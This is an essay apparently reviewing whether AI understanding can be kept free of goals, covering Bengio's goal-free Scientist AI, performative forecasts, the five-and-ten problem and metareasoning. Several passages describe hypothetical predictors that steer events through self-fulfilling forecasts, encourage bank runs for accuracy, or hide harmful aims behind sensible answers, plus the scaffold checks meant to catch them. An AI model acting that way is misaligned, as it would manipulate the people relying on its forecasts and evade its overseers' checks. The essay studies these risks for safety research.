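*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposed system without goals, into two components. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asks whether a drug damages the liver, the world model might generate several explanations of the patients' symptoms. The inference machine would then average the answers these explanations imply, giving more weight to the explanations that fit the data better.

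In an overview for LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues claim that understanding of any depth can be separated from preferences about how the world turns out. They say that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act on the world. They want to build a highly intelligent system with few affordances and no goals of its own.

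Much of the available data is text that people wrote for all sorts of purposes, and a program that learns to imitate it may pick up those purposes too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent this by changing the form of the data. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is unsafe, the data would include the statement "the newspaper said on 3 May that the bridge is unsafe", which is true whatever the state of the bridge, instead of "the bridge is unsafe". The trained system, which they call the Predictor, has to infer whether the bridge is unsafe. Only things like direct measurements and proofs go into the data as plain facts.

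Suppose one bridge in ten is unsafe, and a newspaper would report that an unsafe bridge is unsafe with probability 0.9. The newspaper's owner also runs a ferry, so it would call a safe bridge unsafe with probability 0.3. If the newspaper calls a bridge unsafe, the probability that the bridge is unsafe is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27), or 0.25. Whoever does this calculation can account for the owner's wish to sell ferry tickets without sharing that wish.

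Bengio and colleagues also require engineers to train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data. Suppose engineers instead chose between versions by seeing which published forecasts came true. If one version forecast that a bank would fail, and the forecast caused a panic among depositors that made the bank fail, the engineers would favour that version. Over many rounds, they might end up with a Predictor that steered events towards whatever was easiest to predict. A Predictor trained on fixed data can still learn what would happen if it published a forecast, but nothing in its training rewards it for making that happen. Bengio and colleagues call such training *consequence-invariant*.

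Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. Within certain limits, the published forecast sets the chance of a move to the right, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to push the marker toward any position. But left and right are otherwise alike, so a Predictor with no preference should give a move to the right from one position the same probability as a move to the left from its mirror image. If it gives a move to the right a probability of 0.6 at position −3, it must give a move to the right a probability of 0.4 at position 3. A Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 5 would break this rule, because it would push right from both positions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 0 would obey it.

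Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces, because an imperfect Predictor will make some lopsided errors. Symmetrical training can't favour Predictors that push the marker to 5 over Predictors that push it to −5, but it could still produce both kinds equally often. They need a further argument to show that it will seldom produce either.

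### The argument from rarity

Their argument concerns *dangerous* Predictors, meaning those that would raise the chance of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit, even with safety checks in place. Imagine setting up a great many Predictors at random and grouping them by how well they fit the data. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share in a group. Then

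probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

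Bengio and colleagues say this figure is only illustrative, and the errors of a single network are unlikely to be independent. A Predictor that consistently makes one mistake, such as predicting that users who say they feel fine really are fine, might approve all 10,000 messages. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be much closer to one in a hundred. The theorem holds whether or not errors are independent, but it doesn't give a value for R or C, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either directly in practice.

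LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the work as a formal safety case, but the case depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested. Bengio and colleagues describe what converting text into data must achieve but do not give a finished method, and they leave experiments to future work. Danger is also an imperfect proxy for having goals, because a Predictor that slightly favoured dramatic outcomes would have an aim of sorts but might never do enough harm to count as dangerous.

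### Choosing what to find out

One might object that nobody learns much from a fixed set of data, since scientists also need to act by running experiments, looking things up and asking questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that people can take these actions, or an ordinary program around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, can take them. The results can then be added to the data for the next round of training. If a learned component chooses which database to search, a search should count as successful only when it makes the predictions more accurate. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that probabilistic predictions can be turned into designs for experiments, so scientific discovery wouldn't need agents trained by reward.

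A system that chooses experiments to reduce its uncertainty still has a goal, though a limited one, because it is steering towards outcomes in which it knows more. The amount of information is also a poor guide to what is worth knowing. The unseen results of 1,000 coin tosses contain 1,000 bits of information, but the answer to whether a drug works contains at most one. Someone has to decide that the drug matters more. If people decide this for the Scientist AI, its learning will depend on their goals even if the Predictor has none.

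Using the Predictor's knowledge also takes goals. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the chance of a given harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. People choose which harm to check for and how large an increase to allow. The scaffold may also have to choose between honest answers. A published forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing may lead depositors to leave their money in, while a forecast of 90% may make them rush to withdraw it, so either forecast could be accurate once published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in the Scientist AI the scaffold makes this choice, not the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick the less harmful forecast, as long as it followed an explicit rule that people could check.

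Defenders of the design can therefore accept that finding and using knowledge both require goals. They claim only that the goals can be outside the part that understands.

### Whether an idea needs a mind

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the part of an agent that understands could be free of agency. He thinks an idea has meaning only through its place in a mind. For example, a computer can simulate a coffee cup in three dimensions. He counts this as some kind of knowledge, but a person can use her idea of a coffee cup to pick the cup up, talk about it and learn more about it. The simulation isn't connected to any of these abilities until someone does more work.

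Understanding some ideas involves the whole mind, including its agency. The advice to "ask an easier related question" is useless to anything that can't ask questions and investigate them. Similarly, if Alice sees Bob walking with his eyes closed, she makes sense of his short steps and raised arms by asking how she would walk with her own eyes closed, so she uses her agency to understand his.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that ideas have to grow. Almost any idea is provisional, because its subject will turn out to matter in situations nobody has considered. If engineers dredge the harbour, the tide table may become wrong, and someone will have to notice and measure the tides again. He concludes that understanding needs a mind to interpret and extend it. He also holds that minds come from agency, so he thinks that wherever there is new understanding there is an agent, though the agent may have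 been there already.

The argument is weakest in its step from mind to agency, which he largely takes for granted. He says that a mind predicts, describes, compares and updates, and the Predictor is supposed to do all of this. It would also connect its idea of a coffee cup with a vast number of other statements about cups. Alice's case is more persuasive because she seems to use her own ability to plan a walk. But she doesn't adopt Bob's aims, just as people who work out how a burglar would break in don't adopt the burglar's aims.

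The need for ideas to grow is a bigger problem for the Scientist AI. The Predictor reasons in natural-language statements, and Bengio and colleagues rely on new combinations of familiar words to extend its understanding to questions unlike any in its data. Such combinations might be enough to describe a neutron, as a particle in the nucleus with no charge, to someone who had never heard of one. But people often form new concepts because they have started asking different questions, and the design leaves people and the scaffold to ask much of what the Predictor is asked. If the Predictor came to understand far more than they did, they might no longer know what to ask.

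### Searches that find searchers

People can solve a problem without understanding it themselves by running a program that searches for a solution. Benson-Tilsen argues that such a search is likely to find agents. The harder the problem, the more new understanding the program must find. The more it finds, the more likely it is to be able to keep finding more, perhaps almost without limit. He says that anything that can do this is a mind, and that minds have agency.

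Kaarel gives an extreme example in notes on thinking as an infinite endeavour. Suppose someone runs a general prediction method on some weather records with an enormous amount of computing power. It might come to predict the weather much as happened on Earth, with creatures evolving, inventing language, physics and computers, and eventually writing good weather simulations. Those creatures would have many aims besides forecasting. Some people have a similar worry about Solomonoff's method, since one of the short programs it uses might contain a world whose inhabitants try to influence the method's predictions.

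Benson-Tilsen describes a tendency but doesn't estimate its strength. The tendency also depends on what the search is for. A program that searches for a proof of one theorem may return a list of steps, which can't search for anything. The argument is much stronger when the search has to return something that can keep solving new problems, as when engineers train a general predictor.

Bengio and colleagues consider whether part of the Predictor might pursue an aim of its own while the Predictor gave sensible answers. They argue that this part would either show up in the Predictor's explanations or have to cause many coordinated errors on safety questions. They expect such patterns of error to be rare, and their training doesn't reward the resulting harm. They concede that the Predictor might contain beliefs it can't put into words, which its explanations wouldn't reveal.

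Their reply doesn't fully answer Benson-Tilsen, because the training still rewards accuracy. If the most accurate way to answer hard questions is to contain something that investigates them, training will favour Predictors that contain an investigator. If investigators tend to have harmful aims, training could greatly multiply the share of dangerous Predictors, and C would be large. But an investigator's aims might not extend beyond its calculations. A chess program, for example, aims to win the game but not the prize money. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect investigators inside a powerful predictor, but he doesn't show that they would care about the world outside it.

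### A fixed learner or an open-ended one

The commenter who told Kaarel that a short, fixed algorithm can learn everything doesn't think it matters much that no single choice of settings is best everywhere. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, became far better than any human even though nobody found its ideal settings. Ideal settings might have cut its training from 40 million practice games to 20 million, saving about 12 hours.

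Kaarel's notes argue that a designer can't build a system that people understand and that also makes great discoveries. For example, a program could go through every string of symbols in order and check whether each is a valid proof. This program is easy to understand, and with unlimited time it would find every theorem that follows from its axioms. But Kaarel expects it would need more computing power than could fit in the galaxy to prove anything interesting.

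To do better, a program would have to improve how it thinks. A student new to vectors may translate every problem about them into more familiar terms, but later she thinks *in* vectors, and they become part of how she solves other problems. Kaarel expects a successful program to change like this at every level until it consists largely of what it has learned. Its designer would know the rules it started with, but trying to understand the program from those rules would be like trying to understand living things from the laws of physics.

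Another participant was sceptical of the fixed algorithm for different reasons. Nobody has written down the brain's algorithm, and it may have limits that people can't detect, just as they don't notice the blind spot in their vision. A chimpanzee would not come up with general relativity no matter how much evidence it saw. AlphaZero's success at board games doesn't show that a learner can master everything.

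Kaarel and the commenter disagree less than it seems. A fixed algorithm could produce ways of thinking that never stop changing, and Kaarel accepts that a brilliant mathematical system could arise on a base that people understand. They disagree mainly about how much someone learns about the system by understanding that base.

If the commenter is right, a designer could specify a learner without mentioning any goal and add a goal later. AlphaZero learned chess by trying to win. Its algorithm could presumably have learned to lose instead, so it is separable from any *particular* goal. But because AlphaZero had a goal while it learned, its success doesn't show that a learner could learn without any goal.

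If Kaarel is right, a designer could still write down a goal at the start, but the agent would come to interpret it through ways of thinking the designer had never seen. Kaarel remarks that people can't yet alter many features of their brains' reward systems, but they can change what those systems reward. Someone who enrols at a school may start to find learning more rewarding, and someone who takes up a game seriously may come to enjoy playing it well. Their reward systems work as they did before, but they now pursue different things. An agent's values might likewise change even if the part its designer had set aside for its goals stayed the same.

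### Results that would count

The best evidence that understanding doesn't need goals would be a Predictor, trained only on fixed data, that explained new findings as well as the best goal-directed systems. Testers would then have to check it for hidden aims. They could let its forecasts influence events, as in the example of the marker, and see whether it kept pushing towards the same outcome when the evidence gave no reason to expect it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different random starting points, grouping those that fit the data about equally well, and searching the groups for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because testers might have missed some.

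Benson-Tilsen's view would gain support if, as questions became harder, Predictors trained only for accuracy began to pursue the same aims across unrelated questions. But the aims might still be a side effect of training. To rule that out, experimenters would have to show that the Predictors could no longer discover anything new once their aims were removed, and that no other training method produced equally good Predictors without aims.

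The commenter could support the case for a fixed learner by writing the algorithm and running it with several goals. Each copy would have to make important discoveries and still pursue its original goal after its ways of thinking had changed. Kaarel's claim is about an endless process, so no number of failed attempts could prove it. It would become more credible if only systems that had rebuilt their own learning methods made great discoveries, and if the designers of the original methods could no longer tell what those systems were trying to do.

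## Whether the division survives when an agent predicts its own actions

An agent's future depends partly on what the agent does, so a world model that predicts that future accurately needs a self-model that predicts the agent's choices. The agent's beliefs then include a prediction of what it will do, which its values were supposed to decide.

### An agent inside its own model

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function that turns each sequence of button presses into a result, and look for the sequence with the best result. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and her own action is a fact about that world. She will take only one action, so it isn't clear what it means for her to choose the best of several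 when the others will never happen.

Most theories of choice put the agent in Alexei's position. The expected utility formula needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent does A, for every act A it could perform. Savage's agent has probabilities for the weather but not for her own acts, and AIXI treats its environment as a separate machine. Jeffrey's theory does give the agent's own actions probabilities. In that theory, the usual way to work out what would follow from an act is to use a conditional probability:

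P(o | A) = P(o and A) / P(A)

Suppose a woman is certain that she will take her umbrella. The probability that she leaves it at home is 0, and so is the probability that she leaves it and gets wet. Her probability of getting wet if she leaves it is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. She can't compare the two acts, only because she is certain which one she will choose.

### The five-and-ten problem

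Demski and Garrabrant's main example is an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program with access to its own code and to the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The program spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes five, it gets x dollars, and if it takes ten, it gets y dollars". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

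This looks safe, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five dollars, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent will find it, see that five is more than nothing, and take the five.
2. It will then get five dollars, so the first half of S is true.
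3. It won't take the ten. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own code.
5. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So the agent can prove S. It finds the proof and takes the five.

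Every step is valid, and S is true, but only because the agent took the five. Thinking longer doesn't help, because a long search allows the agent to find the proof.

The agent's goal doesn't change. It still prefers ten dollars to five, and it still compares x with y. But its goal no longer determines which bill it takes, because a belief about what it will do has made the ten-dollar bill look worthless.

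Demski and Garrabrant point out that this agent takes the five partly because its program makes ten the default and five the response to a proof. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each bill would bring and acts on the first one it finds. Its choice depends on the order of its search. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the shortest proofs describe what the world pays. But if the world's code does the same thing in a more complicated way, the misleading proof may be the shortest. The order of a search seems to belong to understanding if anything does, yet here it determines which bill the agent takes.

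Someone who thinks goals and understanding are separate can reply that the agent doesn't understand its situation. A world model is supposed to predict what *would* follow from each action, and taking the ten would have brought ten dollars. The agent has confused this with the logician's "if", which can't be used to predict the results of actions that nobody takes. This is a good reply, but the defender still has to explain how an agent that can predict its own choice can work out what would have followed from a different one.

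### Predictions that make themselves true

Beliefs can also make themselves true without any proofs about proofs. Suppose an agent has a task. If it believes its chance of finishing is at least 0.5, it works steadily and finishes with probability 0.9. If it believes its chance is lower, it makes little effort and finishes with probability 0.1.

We can measure a belief's accuracy by counting success as 1 and failure as 0, then squaring the difference between the belief and the result. An agent that believes it has a 0.9 chance of finishing has an error of 0.01 if it finishes and 0.81 if it doesn't, so its expected error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

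| Belief | Actual chance of finishing | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 that an agent will finish a task are both accurate, and their expected errors are equal. More experience won't favor either belief, because each produces the record that confirms it. Over a hundred tasks, a confident agent will finish about 90 and a doubtful one about 10.

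If accuracy doesn't favor either belief, the agent must choose between them on some other basis, and the obvious candidate is what it wants. If finishing is worth 10 to the agent and failing is worth 0, believing it will finish with probability 0.9 has an expected utility of 9, and believing 0.1 has an expected utility of 1. An agent that wanted to fail would choose the 0.1 belief and be just as accurate.

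The agent uses its values only to choose between beliefs that would be accurate if it held them, so this isn't wishful thinking. If it believed it was certain to finish because it liked the idea, it would be wrong, since its chance of finishing would still be 0.9. The agent also needs to know how that chance depends on its confidence, which is an ordinary belief that doesn't depend on what it wants. Beliefs and values therefore still play different roles here, but the agent can't finish forming its beliefs before it consults its values.

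The two beliefs no longer tie if confidence raises the chance of finishing only to 0.8. The expected error of the confident belief is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while that of the doubtful belief is still 0.09. An agent that chose its beliefs to be as accurate as possible would therefore expect to fail, and would usually be right. It would in effect have a second goal, to be predictable, which would conflict with its goal of finishing.

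Sometimes no belief an agent could have about its own success would be accurate. If confidence made the agent careless, so that it finished with probability 0.1 when it believed its chance was at least 0.5, and with probability 0.9 when it believed its chance was lower, every belief would be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which someone has to map a road while it is being built, knowing that the builders will look at her map and then build something different.

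Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that affect what they forecast. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still what the forecaster believes once she has made it. If the chance of an event varies smoothly with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point. Their example is again a published forecast that can start or prevent a run on a bank. If a newspaper's AI gives a run probability p, the actual chance of one is

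f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The formula also gives the expected error of other forecasts.

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The two outer fixed points tie at an expected error of 0.09, as the two beliefs about the task did. A forecast that a run is certain is slightly wrong, but it has a lower expected error than any of the accurate forecasts because it frightens so many depositors that the result becomes easier to predict. Rewarding the AI for a low error would therefore encourage bank runs, which is why Bengio and colleagues would train their Predictor only on past data.

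Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond squared error to all *strictly proper* scoring rules, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome always does best by reporting exactly what she believes. For every such rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point isn't the best forecast. When an event has just two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as she likes. But if there are several fixed points, such a rule will favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee forecasts as accurate as she likes.

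An agent's values don't have to determine which fixed point it reaches, however. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe procedures that improve the forecast while holding the chance of the event fixed, then recalculate that chance and repeat. In the simplest version, each new forecast is the chance that the last one produced. If the newspaper's AI starts at 0.5, its next forecast is 0.476, and it continues down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, its next forecast is 0.718, and it continues up to 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate, and the starting forecast determines which one the procedure reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues think this would probably be safer in an AI that only makes predictions, since the procedure doesn't select a fixed point for the sake of a goal.

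An agent with a goal can do badly if chance determines which accurate belief it settles on. If it starts out believing that its chance of success is 0.4, the same procedure takes that belief to 0.1, and the agent will then fail nine times in ten at something it wants to do and could usually have done. Evidence won't correct the belief, because it is accurate. The agent can do better only if its values influence which accurate belief it adopts.

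### Leaving the choice open

An agent could avoid this problem by never being certain what it will do. If it gives every action a probability above zero, however small, then no conditional probability is 0/0 and it can compare its options again. Agents might seem to have this uncertainty automatically, since even one that knows its own code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will work. An agent also can't hold a complete model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the agent.

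Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty often isn't enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. The probabilities may also be well defined but absurd. In one of their examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be malfunctioning. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

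The agent can learn about that path by occasionally taking it. In *epsilon-exploration*, an agent takes each available action now and then, regardless of how good it expects the action to be. It must not be able to predict when it will do this, or it could treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of its next action. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times will then sometimes take the ten and learn that it gets ten dollars.

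Exploration bases the agent's expectations on experience, so the agent's goal can again determine its choice. But exploration only teaches the agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and won't hire anyone who would steal. The interviewer may not foresee a theft that the applicant commits at random, or may dismiss it as an oddity, so exploration suggests that stealing is profitable. But if the applicant concluded that she should routinely steal, the interviewer would see this and turn her down.

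### Asking what would have happened

Instead of waiting for experience, an agent could reason about counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it did something it won't do. This would give it a result for each possible action, as Alexei has, and would directly answer the defender's question about the ten-dollar bill.

People seem to predict their own actions without difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant ask what someone who knows she will take the ten dollars thinks would happen if she took the five. The answer is easy if she considers only the money, but if she also reasons about herself, she may reach a strange conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because the strange prediction is about the worse option. The program in the five-and-ten problem makes an equally strange prediction about the better option and has no way to detect that it is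 strange.

Nobody has yet written down a general rule that gives an agent sensible counterfactuals about itself. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answers look obvious to us because we are outside the problem. Whoever describes the problem has already divided the world into an agent and a place where different agents could be put, which is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world can't observe how its surroundings would respond to an agent that chose differently.

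A manager who relies on an expert's advice has a similar difficulty. If she asks what each of two projects would earn and chooses the one with the better forecast, she can check only that project's forecast. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't rely on such forecasts to choose the best action, and later researchers found ways to avoid the problem. The manager can get accurate forecasts by sometimes choosing at random, as an exploring agent does. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that she can instead let the expert choose the project and pay him in proportion to how good the result is for her. He then has a reason to choose the best one, but only because the payment makes him share her goal. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a third method, in which several experts compete and each gains only what the others lose.

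Paying the expert by results gets the manager a good decision, but it doesn't keep prediction and valuing apart, because the expert making the forecasts now cares how things turn out. The other two methods keep them apart, but they require the manager to accept some bad projects or hire more experts.

### Agents that expect to be themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues proposed a framework in which the agent predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole *universe*, including the agent and its surroundings. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability, which it updates after every action and observation. From these hypotheses it gets a self-model and an environment model, which predicts what it will observe after any given action.

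The best version of this agent ignores its self-model when choosing. It uses the environment model to work out how much reward each possible policy would bring, so a belief such as "I will take the five" can't settle the matter by itself. To make the environment model well defined, Meulemans and colleagues require a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the agent must give every possible history some probability. They note that including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough.

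This avoids 0/0, but Demski and Garrabrant's warning about the cosmic ray still applies. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses. It gives probability 0.999 to a universe in which it takes the five and gets 5 dollars, and 0.001 to one in which it takes either bill at random and gets 0, 1, 5 or 10 dollars, all equally likely. Taking the ten would rule out the first universe, so the agent expects to get 4 dollars if it takes the ten, the average of the random payments. It expects almost 5 dollars if it takes the five, so it does, which makes its prediction true.

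This mistake would be less likely with a broader set of hypotheses, which would include simple universes in which the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars. Meulemans and colleagues' agents apply Solomonoff's method of weighting programs to whole universes, but the same gap appears in the results. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a group of such agents will come to act in the way that is best *according to each agent's beliefs*, but further conditions are needed to ensure that this is also best in fact.

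These results require the agent to give some probability to the universe it is in, which contains the agent and its reasoning. If it does, its predictions of itself and its surroundings will become accurate as it learns. The requirement is hard to meet when two agents predict each other. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its list of hypotheses, the first agent's best policy may change. The second must then add that new policy to its own list, which may change the second agent's best policy, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress by proving that there is a predictor whose hypotheses already include programs that use the same predictor.

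Their framework therefore restores accurate self-prediction. But the agent with the task couldn't decide from accuracy alone whether to be confident or doubtful, because its predictions would be accurate either way. Meulemans and colleagues note that the universe the agent ends up in depends on the probabilities it starts with, since these affect how it acts.

They also describe agents that use less computation by planning only a few steps ahead and relying on the self-model to predict what they will do after that. These agents' predictions about themselves do influence their choices. Suppose a task takes two days, each day's work has a value of −1, and finishing has a value of 5. An agent that plans one step ahead, and thinks it has only a 0.1 chance of doing the second day's work, expects −1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = −0.6 from starting. It therefore doesn't start, and never finds out what it would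 have done on the second day. If it thought the chance was 0.9, it would expect 2.6 and start.

An agent that plans two steps ahead can work out what it will do on the second day instead of guessing. After the first day, doing the second day's work will be worth 4 and not doing it will be worth nothing, so the agent concludes that it will do the work and that starting is worth 3. It uses its goal to settle what the shallower planner left to a prediction. Meulemans and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, even agents that plan one step ahead eventually choose as well as an agent that plans without limit, because their self-models learn to predict the results of their planning.

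The framework's most distinctive feature is that an agent's own choice can be evidence about the rest of the world. In Jeffrey's theory, too, a traveller's turning left made it more likely that the golden city was on the left. Treating a choice as evidence is more reasonable when the world contains similar agents than it was in the traveller's case, where it seemed absurd. Suppose an agent plays a game once against a copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

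An agent that thinks there is a 0.9 chance that its copy will choose as it does expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists object that its choice doesn't *cause* the copy's choice. If the agent treats the copy's choice as already settled, defecting earns it 1 more whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues mention this causal approach as an alternative but take the first one, partly because it lets similar agents cooperate and partly because it suits current AI models, which learn what tends to occur together. Two agents that take different approaches could have the same goal and the same information about the copy, and differ only in what they count as a consequence of acting.

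The game also shows that changing an agent's goal can make some of its beliefs false. Suppose an engineer gives one of the two copies a new goal and leaves its beliefs alone. It will still expect the other copy to choose as it does, though the two now want different things. Changing AIXI's utility function wouldn't make any of its beliefs about its environment false, because none of them is about AIXI. But an agent that models itself has beliefs about what it wants and who resembles it, and some of these will be false until it learns that its goal has changed.

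## Whether the division survives when an agent chooses how to think

An agent that can predict its own reasoning may also be able to direct it. It can decide what to think about and when to stop, and perhaps rewrite the procedures it reasons with. It bases these decisions on what it values, and they change what it understands.

### What a thought is worth

Standard decision theory assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from its evidence, so it doesn't model decisions about what to work out. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine someone who wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass on all but the easiest numbers, although the answer follows from the number itself. To represent these people's uncertainty, Halpern and Pass have to allow "impossible"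 states of the world in which a prime number isn't prime.

The usual way of valuing information has a similar gap. Someone wants to learn a secret number kept in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't help her guess the secret number, so the usual method assigns those digits no value. But they reduce the combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million.

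In 1968, Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they were likely to improve a decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related papers. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that they define the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing the computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

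Suppose Clara is choosing between two savings accounts. Account A pays 10 pounds. Account B's payout depends on a complicated formula in the bank's leaflet. At a glance, she thinks there is a 0.25 chance that it comes to 14 pounds and a 0.75 chance of about 7.33, so she expects 9. Doing the calculation would take effort she would pay 0.5 pounds to avoid. It wouldn't give her any new evidence, since everything she needs is in the leaflet.

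If she doesn't do the sum, she will choose A and get 10. If she does, she will choose B when it pays 14 and A otherwise, so her expected payoff is 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 10 = 11. Dan has the same leaflet, makes the same first guess and finds the sum equally tiring, but he cares only 0.4 times as much about money.

| | Clara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A without thinking | 10 | 4 |
| Do the sum, then choose | 11 − 0.5 = 10.5 | 4.4 − 0.5 = 3.9 |

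Clara does the sum and Dan doesn't. If it comes to 14, she will be certain that B pays more, while he will still think there is only a 0.25 chance of it. They had the same evidence and started with the same beliefs, and they now believe different things because they value money differently. (Multiplying all of Dan's utilities by 0.4 would have made no difference, but the cost of his effort has stayed the same.)

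A computation can also be informative without being worth doing. If account B could pay anything from 2 pounds to 9.90, calculating the exact amount would tell Clara a lot, but she would choose A whatever the result. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that the value of one more computation, not counting the resources it uses, equals the information it provides if the agent must state probabilities and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For an agent that must pick an option, the most informative computation may have only a tiny fraction of the value of the best one.

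What an agent finds out about one option can even depend on the value of another. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Investigating either one subtracts 0.2 from what the agent ends up with. If the agent also has a third option worth 0, it should start by investigating the first, but if the third is worth 1, it should start with the second.

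Agents who stop thinking at different points may end up with opposite beliefs. Halpern and Pass describe two people who read the same series of evidence and stop once they are sure enough, because reading takes effort. If they start with slightly different beliefs, they can reach opposite conclusions. A difference in what is at stake could have the same effect. Suppose Clara and Dan each have the same 13 letters about a builder, and start with even odds that he is honest. The first three letters suggest that he is honest, the other ten suggest that he isn't, and each letter doubles the odds of the conclusion it supports. Dan only wants a shelf put up, so he stops when the odds reach 8 to 1, after three letters, and believes the builder is honest. Clara is having a house built and won't stop before 128 to 1, so she reads all 13 letters and concludes that he is dishonest.

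Something like this may happen in real decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observed that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan enrolled in them much less often than new professors did. Halpern and Pass point out that someone who is fairly happy with her plan may reasonably decide that it isn't worth studying the others. This is only one of several explanations Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested.

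Someone who thinks goals and understanding are separate can reply that values determine which computations an agent runs, but not the results. If Dan did the sum, he would also get 14. His estimate of 0.25 was reasonable, and if he judges many builders honest at odds of 8 to 1, he should be right about eight times in nine. He and Clara have learned different things, like two copies of AIXI that try different actions, though neither reasoned badly. An engineer could make Dan care more about money without changing any of his existing beliefs.

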